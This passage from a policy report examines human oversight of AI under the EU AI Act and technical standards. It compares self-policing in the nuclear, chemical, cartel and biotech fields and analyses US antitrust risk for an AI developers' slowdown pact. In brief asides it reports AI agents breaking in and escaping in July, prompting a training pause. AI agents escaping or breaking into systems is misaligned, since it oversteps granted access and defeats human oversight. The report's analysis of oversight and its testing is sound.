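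A standard can have the most force when a law backs it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show regulators that it meets those requirements.

### What must a person be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice problems, interpret and override their output, stop them safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately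 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. An ordinary AI agent that pays a wholesaler's suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk list, so neither article would help the wholesaler's clerk.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. It had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. Their draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn Article 14 into requirements that engineers can test.

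Depending on standards therefore weakened the law, at least temporarily. Companies need to know what compliance involves, so some delay was reasonable. But the experts who write the standards often work for the firms that must follow them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that companies and consultancies employed more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards.

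International standards treat control in more technical terms. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, describes how a person or another system can observe and change an AI system's state, and take over from it. It also considers the time and effort a handover takes, which the aviation study showed can determine whether a sleepy pilot is able to help. A separate guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, has been in preparation. It would advise firms rather than give auditors requirements to check.

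Standards for AI agents are newer and mainly concern how software connects. The Model Context Protocol, now under the Agentic AI Foundation, lets agents use outside tools. Its specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can stop an agent from using a tool, but in standards language "should" is a recommendation. Its designers also acknowledge that the protocol can't enforce its safety principles by itself.

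Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, deals more directly with approval. If the buyer is present, they sign the final purchase. Otherwise, they sign instructions in advance, which might set a maximum price, and the agent can act within them. The signatures let a bank check what the person authorized.

| Standard or law | What it asks for | How oversight could still be nominal |
|---|---|---|
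| Article 14 | A person can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | The person has a stop button but no time to use it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm assigns responsibility and manages risk | The procedures exist but reviewers approve everything |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A person or another system can observe and take control | The designated controller is another AI |
| Model Context Protocol | A person should be able to refuse a tool's use | The user switches approvals off |
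| Agent Payments Protocol | A person signs a purchase or sets limits beforehand | The limits are so broad that they rule out little |

### Can a firm pass with a clerk who approves everything?

If Article 14 applied in the case of the clerk who has nine seconds for each payment, the developer could supply clear explanations, an override and a stop button. The employer could train the clerk and put the authority to refuse payments in the job description. An inspector with a checklist might approve the arrangement, because neither article sets a minimum time for each decision.

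A court could still examine whether human review was real, whatever a company's documents say. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Having reviewers therefore didn't exempt Uber from European data protection rules on fully automated decisions. But the drivers had to go to court to establish this, and most people affected by an automated decision won't sue.

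A standard could require auditors to test the clerk directly. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and an auditor could similarly slip false invoices into the payment queue. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method. A rule that required reviewers to catch, say, 80% of planted errors would force firms to give reviewers enough time or send them fewer cases.

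Firms have little reason to volunteer for such a test. A poor result would show that their oversight doesn't work, and an injured customer could use it against them in court. The existing standards don't set a minimum detection rate for human reviewers, so a firm can get certified without finding out whether its oversight works.

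## How has self-policing fared in other industries?

Self-policing has worked best when outsiders could inspect a firm and penalize it for breaches. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since the early 1980s, and their plants have become much more reliable. American chemical companies adopted a joint safety code in 1989 that had no real penalties, and those that joined cut their pollution no faster than those that stayed out. Price cartels and scientists' limits on genetic research have had mixed results.

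### A chemical code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Canadian companies launched a joint programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership four years later.

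Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered firms' procedures but did not limit how much they could pollute. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each firm assessed itself and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

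In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They took emissions from the plants' mandatory reports to the US government for 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and type.

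The firms that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. They improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could truthfully report large cuts that the programme probably hadn't caused.

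King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care made it harder for outsiders to tell poor performers from careful firms. AI pledges carry the same risk when every signatory gets equal credit. But members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look worse by comparison, and emissions were only one of the programme's concerns. Economists who compared similar plants between 1988 and 2001 found that Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but made accidents less likely. Members may have taken accidents more seriously because an explosion hurts the company that causes it much more than routine emissions do.

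The industry responded to criticism by adding outside checks. In 2002 a defender of the programme, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, pointed to its new management system and outside verification of security. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

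One likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management systems, as they do under the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, and a company with a well-documented system can still pollute. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The results after 2005 suggest that evaluation achieves little without outside pressure.

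### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December because they expected another accident to ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of INPO, takes its title from a utility executive's remark that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The fear was realistic, because the country could get its electricity from other sources. Wallace (2011) reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that the industry lost 100 planned plants after the accident. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than its owner's insurance covers.

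INPO inspects each site every two years. A team of about 20 studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. About a third of the inspectors are permanent staff and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for that one inspection, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

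Each plant then receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and shows them the grades for every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. One chief executive called the method "management by embarrassment". The grade also affects a plant's insurance premium and coverage, according to Wallace, a former nuclear executive.

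INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. By 2000 it had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox.

The best-known test of INPO's power was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) recounts that managers there failed to fix problems INPO had found in several inspections. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. INPO then set up an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The NRC had already shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, so the company needed to satisfy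 its critics before it could earn money from the plant again. Industry observers still often cite the case as proof that INPO can enforce its recommendations by itself.

INPO also had to decide who should see its findings, a problem that METR now faces at Anthropic. At first it sent inspection reports to the whole industry to shame weak plants, but executives worried about their risks and the inspectors toned them down. INPO now gives the full report only to the plant's owner and shares lessons with other plants without naming the site. The other chief executives see the plant's grade. Rival AI developers could similarly receive an evaluator's verdict without the details.

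The plants did improve. Wallace reports that a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2011, and that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but also mention changes in regulation, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and payment schemes that rewarded reliability.

The utilities also had much less reason to cheat than AI companies do, because they hardly competed with one another. Most had regional monopolies, so a careful utility didn't lose customers to a careless one, and regulators let them charge customers for reasonable costs, including safety.

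This changed when about half of American reactors passed to companies that sell power at market prices. Taylor and Wolak warned that owners might keep a reactor running despite doubts about its safety when prices were high. With their figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run earns about $40,000 an hour above that cost when power sells for $55 per megawatt-hour. It earns nearly $3 million an hour above cost at $3,000, a price the Texas market reached in the summer of 2011.

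The fear that competition would make nuclear reactors less safe seems exaggerated so far. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after reactors were sold. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller benefit, which was not statistically significant without data from 2008 and 2009. But reactor owners have a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns because a reactor earns money only while it runs, whereas AI developers can often earn more by releasing a model before they finish checking it.

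American utilities did worse with coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired plants. They adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and federal regulators stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash, as the commission recounts. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which accepted close inspection of its nuclear plants by INPO but mismanaged its coal ash. This suggests that the surrounding rules mattered more than the organization's character.

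The nuclear model may be hard to copy. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that the oil industry has many more companies and projects than nuclear power, more varied technology, and executives who worry about revealing their methods. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they share the oil industry's concern about trade secrets.

### What ends a price cartel?

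A price cartel is an agreement among competitors to charge more or sell less than they would separately. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of research on cartels, found that they last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, but others last five to ten years, and some last decades.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow found that 81 international cartels caught by American or European authorities since 1990 had lasted an average of 8.1 years. They acknowledge that prosecutors are less likely to notice very short-lived cartels, so the true average is probably lower.

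Cheating seldom ends a cartel. In the case studies in the 2006 survey, it ended fewer than a tenth of the agreements. Disputes over how to share the market or adjust the terms ended about a quarter, and new competitors ended just over a third. The members of the vitamin B6 cartel, for example, gave up in 1994, after Chinese producers' share of the world market had risen from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels in the later study, sometimes after a member had confessed in return for leniency.

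Cartels survive cheating partly because they watch for it. Four-fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and about a third agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales differed from the plan. A company that sold too much vitamin A, for example, had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year. Cartels with compensation rules were less likely to collapse, but collapse was more likely among those that retaliated against cheats. Retaliation may be a result of a cartel's failure as well as a cause, but the pattern is still a reason for concern about AI agreements that rely on the threat of a renewed race. An agreement could instead require a developer that moved faster than agreed to wait longer before training its next model.

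Levenstein and Suslow also found that a cartel was more likely to collapse when a member couldn't earn enough to cover its interest payments, because a company close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profits. This fits the role of the discount factor in the two-firm example. They found no sign that cartels with more members broke up sooner, although theory predicts it. Most of these cartels were small, with 7.4 members on average, and many of the large ones relied on a trade association to organize them.

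An agreement to hold back a technology is vulnerable to cheating, competition from outsiders and the need to renegotiate when conditions change. The light-bulb makers in the Phoebus cartel, founded in 1924, agreed to limit the life of household bulbs to 1,000 hours. They sent samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. Some cheated by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than customers' homes supplied, which made the bulbs last longer. Cheap Japanese bulbs also took sales from the members, and the Second World War ended the agreement.

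Cartels have an advantage over an AI agreement because restraint raises their members' profits immediately. AI companies that hold back give up revenue now to reduce the chance of an accident later. But a cartel has to hide from the authorities, while AI companies could use auditors openly if their agreement were lawful. It might not be, since the European Commission has fined carmakers for jointly limiting how well their cars cleaned exhaust fumes.

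In one sample of 54 cartels described in the 2006 survey, technological change was decisive in ending only four. But the cartels made products such as rubber and zinc, while an AI agreement would have to cope with new models every few months.

### Scientists who agreed to wait

In 1974, molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend only those gene-splicing experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that spliced in DNA from viruses linked to tumours. Laboratories around the world complied for about seven months, although nobody could punish them for refusing.

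In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed how research could resume. Experiments with a higher estimated risk would need stricter precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed rules, and researchers who broke them could lose their federal grants.

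Competition soon tested the NIH's rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene. The team used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified one. The public learned of the breach only months later. The rules survived, and the NIH relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

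Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for a short pause with a clear purpose. It's weaker evidence that companies would accept a long pause, because hardly anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974. Scientists mainly risked losing credit for a discovery, and most of those in the US depended on the same public funder.

Scientists have also tried to limit the editing of human embryos. A child who grows from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Many countries also prohibited such pregnancies by law.

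In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had alerted the public. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had practised medicine illegally and forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

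The punishment came too late for the children, but it probably deterred others. Nobody else had publicly claimed such a birth by the end of 2025. China also made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. But the commercial temptation is growing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised almost $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be done safely.

He Jiankui's case is worrying for AI because the people best placed to notice a breach kept quiet. He revealed his work himself because he wanted recognition, but a developer that secretly used a forbidden model to speed up its research would have strong reason to hide it.

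### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these cases on six conditions that should make an agreement easier to keep.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators | Price cartels | Asilomar | Embryo editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No | Yes | Usually | Partly | No | Partly |
| Visible breaches | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shared blame for accidents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
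| Penalties | Hardly any | Yes | Sometimes | From 1976 | Yes | Hardly any |
| Regulator in the background | Partly | Yes | Hostile | From 1976 | In many countries | Partly |
| Slow technical change | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | No | No |
| Result | No faster cuts in pollution | Lasting improvement | About five years on average | Pause held, rules later relaxed | Serious breach, then prison | Undecided |

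Frontier AI most resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, but it has fewer companies and changes much faster. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are few enough to negotiate directly, but they score only "partly" because Chinese laboratories and many developers of open-weight models are outside the group. An agreement on how businesses use AI would resemble Responsible Care even more, because it would have to cover thousands of firms.

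Outsiders can detect only some breaches because they can't see how a developer uses its unreleased models. Embedded evaluators don't yet inspect every AI developer or grade developers on a common scale, whereas INPO does both for US nuclear plants.

An AI accident also damages the whole industry's reputation, but perhaps not enough to frighten every company into restraint. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can replace nuclear power, whereas governments consider banks essential, so the financial industry can survive a disaster it caused. AI increasingly resembles finance in this respect, because the stock market and competition with China both give the US government reasons to keep the industry going. Companies kept releasing models even after the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

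No AI developer faces a fine for breaking a promise to a rival, and a developer can rewrite the safety framework that California law requires it to follow. The federal government has held back particular models, but no American agency licenses frontier developers or routinely inspects them with the power to shut them down, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with reactors.

Fast technical change may be the hardest condition to handle. INPO can inspect a reactor every two years because the reactor changes little in between, but an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. Asilomar suggests that rules can keep up if someone has the authority to revise them as evidence arrives. The NIH had that authority because it controlled the grants, but AI companies have no equivalent body whose revisions they must accept.

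## Does antitrust law forbid competitors to agree on restraint?

Antitrust law lets competitors share safety research and write safety standards together, but a contract among AI developers to slow down would seriously risk breaking it. No court has ruled on such a contract. The closest test so far is a class action that four AI subscribers filed on 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed a slower pace.

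The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, because a firm that promises its goods to one customer can't sell them to another. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has therefore applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. Judges ask whether the defendants made an agreement, how strictly to judge it and whether its benefits excuse it. If the defendants lose, they may owe their customers three times the customers' losses from the agreement.

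### Acting alone and copying rivals

A developer that slows down by itself doesn't violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Competitors are also allowed to watch and imitate one another. In *Brooke Group* (1993) the Supreme Court called such parallel behaviour "not in itself unlawful", even when it raises prices.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to sue competitors who all show the same restraint. Customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. None of the companies had seriously tried to enter a neighbour's market, and one chief executive had said that doing so might earn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents. Each company might have had its own reasons to stay out, so the customers had to allege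 facts that made an agreement plausible, not just possible.

If OpenAI adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, the similarity alone wouldn't prove a conspiracy, because OpenAI could say it had read about the idea and liked it.

Conditional pledges are riskier. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy, even without proof that the distributors had discussed the plan among themselves, because each went along with it knowing that it depended on the others. In 2000 a federal appeals court found an agreement among toy makers partly because they had refused to restrict sales to warehouse clubs unless their competitors did the same. A developer that promises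 to slow down only if its rivals do is making a similar demand.

A company can face enforcement action for proposing an agreement even if no competitor accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, explained on a conference call with investors how the company and its only major rival could end their price war. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC acted under a separate law that private plaintiffs can't invoke.

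Courts also look for conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Anthropic has written that it can't commit to some safety measures unilaterally, because careful developers would fall behind. If the leading developers all slowed down at once, plaintiffs could cite that statement as a sign that each had received assurances from the others. A developer faces less legal risk if it has its own reason to slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its agents escaped in July.

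### How strictly would a court judge a pause?

Once plaintiffs have shown that an agreement exists, the outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, judges condemn certain agreements among competitors without hearing their justification. Price fixing is the standard example. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, and Felstead warns that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

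Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. Defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. Plaintiffs can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The choice of test matters because plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason. Michael Carrier, a law professor, examined 222 cases that American courts decided under it between 1999 and 2009. Plaintiffs lost 97% of them because they couldn't show harm to competition.

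AI developers have some arguments for the gentler test. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a college sports association's limits on televised football games, because teams can't sell a sporting contest without agreeing on some rules. The association still lost. Felstead notes that judges may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, and no Supreme Court decision squarely covers an agreement to slow innovation. During a pause, developers could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. They would be limiting how fast the product improved, which is somewhat different from limiting how much they sold.

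That difference might not help them much. Customers pay for AI subscriptions partly because they expect better models, and a court could easily see a joint limit on improvement as a limit on what the companies compete over most.

### Does safety count as a justification?

The most discouraging precedent for a safety pact is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided in favour of competition. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

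The society lost under the rule of reason, so avoiding the per se rule wouldn't be enough to protect AI developers. They would have to explain how their agreement helped competition. Arguing that racing could cause a disaster would repeat the engineers' failed argument. A better defence would be that customers will buy more AI agents if they can trust that someone approves large payments, because that argument concerns the market itself. The Court also accepted that professional ethics can regulate and promote competition, which leaves room for rules against deceiving clients or claiming skills one doesn't have.

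In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for necessary care. The Court rejected this as another claim that customers would choose badly if the market gave them what they asked for. A court could reject a similar argument from AI developers if they jointly refused to sell agents that act without human approval to businesses that wanted them. But the Court did not apply the per se rule to the dentists, and said that it had been slow to apply it to the rules of professional associations.

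*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) was more favourable to professions. The association restricted its members' advertising of discounts and quality, which the FTC regarded as an obvious restraint of trade. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that lower courts should have examined the restrictions more carefully. Patients can't easily judge a dentist's claims, so the restrictions might protect them from misleading advertising and help competition. When an appeals court reconsidered the case, it sided with the dentists.

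The reasoning applies fairly well to rules about oversight. A business buying an AI agent can't easily tell whether the person who supposedly reviews the agent's work has time to do so, and a common rule defining "human-approved" would help it compare products. The reasoning applies much less well to a pause, which doesn't give buyers any information they lack.

Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently than engineering, because the feared harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Developers could also argue that a disaster would shut down the whole market, so a short pause protects competition in the long run. Both arguments are reasonable, but judges would have to accept a forecast about a technology on which experts disagree. One of the antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce,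 a business lobby, also doubted that agencies and courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case.

### Standards that shut out a competitor

Judges are generally friendlier to technical standards, because standards help products work together and tell buyers what they are getting. But judges become hostile when a company uses a standard to keep out a rival.

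*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, which was usually made of steel. A manufacturer of plastic pipe wanted approval under a private fire-safety code that many local governments adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law tripled, and the Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' defence that they had only been trying to influence legislation.

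In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable for a scheme that used its safety code against a manufacturer's new competitor, although the society had gained nothing from it. Both companies made devices that switch off a boiler when its water runs low. An executive of the manufacturer, which led the market, was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He helped write a question to the committee about devices like the competitor's, and the committee's official reply suggested that they were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the reply to customers.

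Both decisions allow a wide range of standards written in good faith. In *Allied Tube*, the Court praised safety standards based on objective expert judgement and on procedures that keep companies with a stake in the result from controlling it. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would need these safeguards more than most, because its founders compete with the developers of open-weight models that its rules might exclude. If the three companies wrote a rule on human approval that only a model hosted by its developer could satisfy, the rule would look much like the steel companies' vote.

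Competitors also risk violating antitrust law if they enforce a standard by boycott. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas heaters claimed that a trade association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that this would violate the Sherman Act if proved. Each bank can therefore decide on its own to accept payments only from certified AI agents, but banks take a much greater legal risk if they agree to refuse payments from uncertified ones.

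### What would losing cost?

Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their loss, plus legal fees. Suppose the members of a pact earn $40 billion a year from customers, and a jury decides that a year of restraint made their products worth 5% less. The loss is $2 billion, so the damages are $6 billion. The customers can collect all of it from any one member, and that member can't make the others pay their share. If one member settles early for $500 million, the rest still owe $5.5 billion, so each member has a reason to settle first.

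In the two-firm example, holding back together was worth $2.4 billion a year more to the firms than racing. A 40% chance of paying $6 billion for each year of restraint would cancel that gain. Assuming that a firm stops adding to its liability when it leaves the pact, even a 10% chance would raise the minimum discount factor from 0.57 to about 0.68, because a firm could limit its legal penalty by breaking its promise.

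The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. It usually reserves criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets, so executives who publicly announce a slowdown probably face little risk of criminal prosecution.

Even if a friendly administration chose not to prosecute, others could still sue the companies. Private parties bring most antitrust cases in the United States, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Felstead points out that a federal decision not to prosecute doesn't bind the states. He thinks the prospect of years in court could deter a company's lawyers from approving a pact, even if it would eventually have survived.

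### From shared research to a formal pause

Developers can cooperate in ways that carry very different degrees of risk. The table starts with the safest and ends with the most dangerous.

| Conduct | Have rivals agreed to hold back? | Likely treatment in the United States | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | No | Rule of reason, low risk | Adding release dates, prices or research plans |
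| Common safety tests | No, only on how to test | Rule of reason, low risk | Agreeing what everyone must do after a failure |
| A standard requiring human approval | Partly | Rule of reason, moderate risk | A rigged vote or a joint boycott |
| A shared auditor that triggers pauses | Arguably, through the auditor | Uncertain, considerable risk | Contracts that take effect only if rivals sign too |
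| A formal agreement to pause | Yes | Possibly per se illegal | Penalties for anyone who keeps working |

OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint testing in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a shortcoming, but the restriction also kept the companies from learning about each other's future products. Sharing details of unreleased models would make the tests more useful, but it would also increase the legal risk, because a company that knows its rival's next model is months away is under less pressure to compete.

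A standard for human approval is easier to defend if it states what an approved product must do and leaves companies free to sell other products. For example, banks could agree on what a reviewer must see before approving a payment, and let each bank decide which payments to review. An agreement that no bank would offer payments without review would be harder to defend, because it would remove a product that some customers want. A joint surcharge for review would be harder still to defend. Felstead warns that an agreement not to undercut one another, even one meant to pay for safety work, could count as price fixing.

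In coordinated pausing, a failed safety test triggers a halt. Felstead ranks the versions of this scheme by how firmly the companies commit themselves, from voluntary pauses, which are legally safest, to a direct contract, which is riskiest. A shared auditor is easier to defend than a contract because its tests are independent and leave the companies little discretion. But when one company fails a test, its rivals have to stop work too, so a court might see the auditor as a go-between. A pause required by law would be lawful, because obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy.

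OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead regards the promise to stop competing as a decision OpenAI can make alone. But the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance, and OpenAI says it would work out the details case by case. The two companies might then have an agreement to limit what they sell.

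### The terms that make a pact work also prove it exists

Felstead observes that the features that make a pact effective, such as firm commitments, notice and penalties, also establish the agreement plaintiffs have to prove. In the two-firm example, a fine of more than $400 million a quarter made racing alone unprofitable. A contract with that fine would give plaintiffs proof of an agreement and of how much the companies thought restraint was costing them.

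Monitoring creates a similar problem, because rivals that exchange figures on training runs and release plans to check each other's promises can also use those figures to avoid competing. Companies take less legal risk if they give the figures to an evaluator that tells rivals only whether each company has kept its promise.

A vague understanding, like the one in the companies' September statements, carries less risk in court, but a rival can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down.

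State law offers a partial way around this. California requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into that framework, and OpenAI independently did the same, each would face a public penalty for skipping the wait without having promised the other anything. Either could still revise its framework, so the arrangement would be weaker than a contract, but rivals would see the change.

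### Subscribers sue over the September statements

The class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

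*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the companies' fears about safety are fake. They also accept that any company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements among companies controlled its safety.

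The plaintiffs' evidence consists of press reports and executives' public statements, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They allege that Amodei's essay of 12 September was the offer and that the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance. As confirmation, they cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said a few days later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite the July statement by AI employees, which described the pressure not to slow down alone.

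Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because Amodei openly invited competitors to join a plan that depended on all of them taking part. The plaintiffs also have more than the parallel conduct that was not enough in *Twombly*, since Lehane confirmed private talks. But their case has several weaknesses.

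It isn't clear what the companies agreed to do. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay in brief posts, but endorsing an essay isn't the same as promising to follow it. The private talks may have concerned the planned standards body or safety tests, which would be much easier to defend than a speed limit. Lehane didn't mention SpaceXAI, so the evidence against that company is especially weak.

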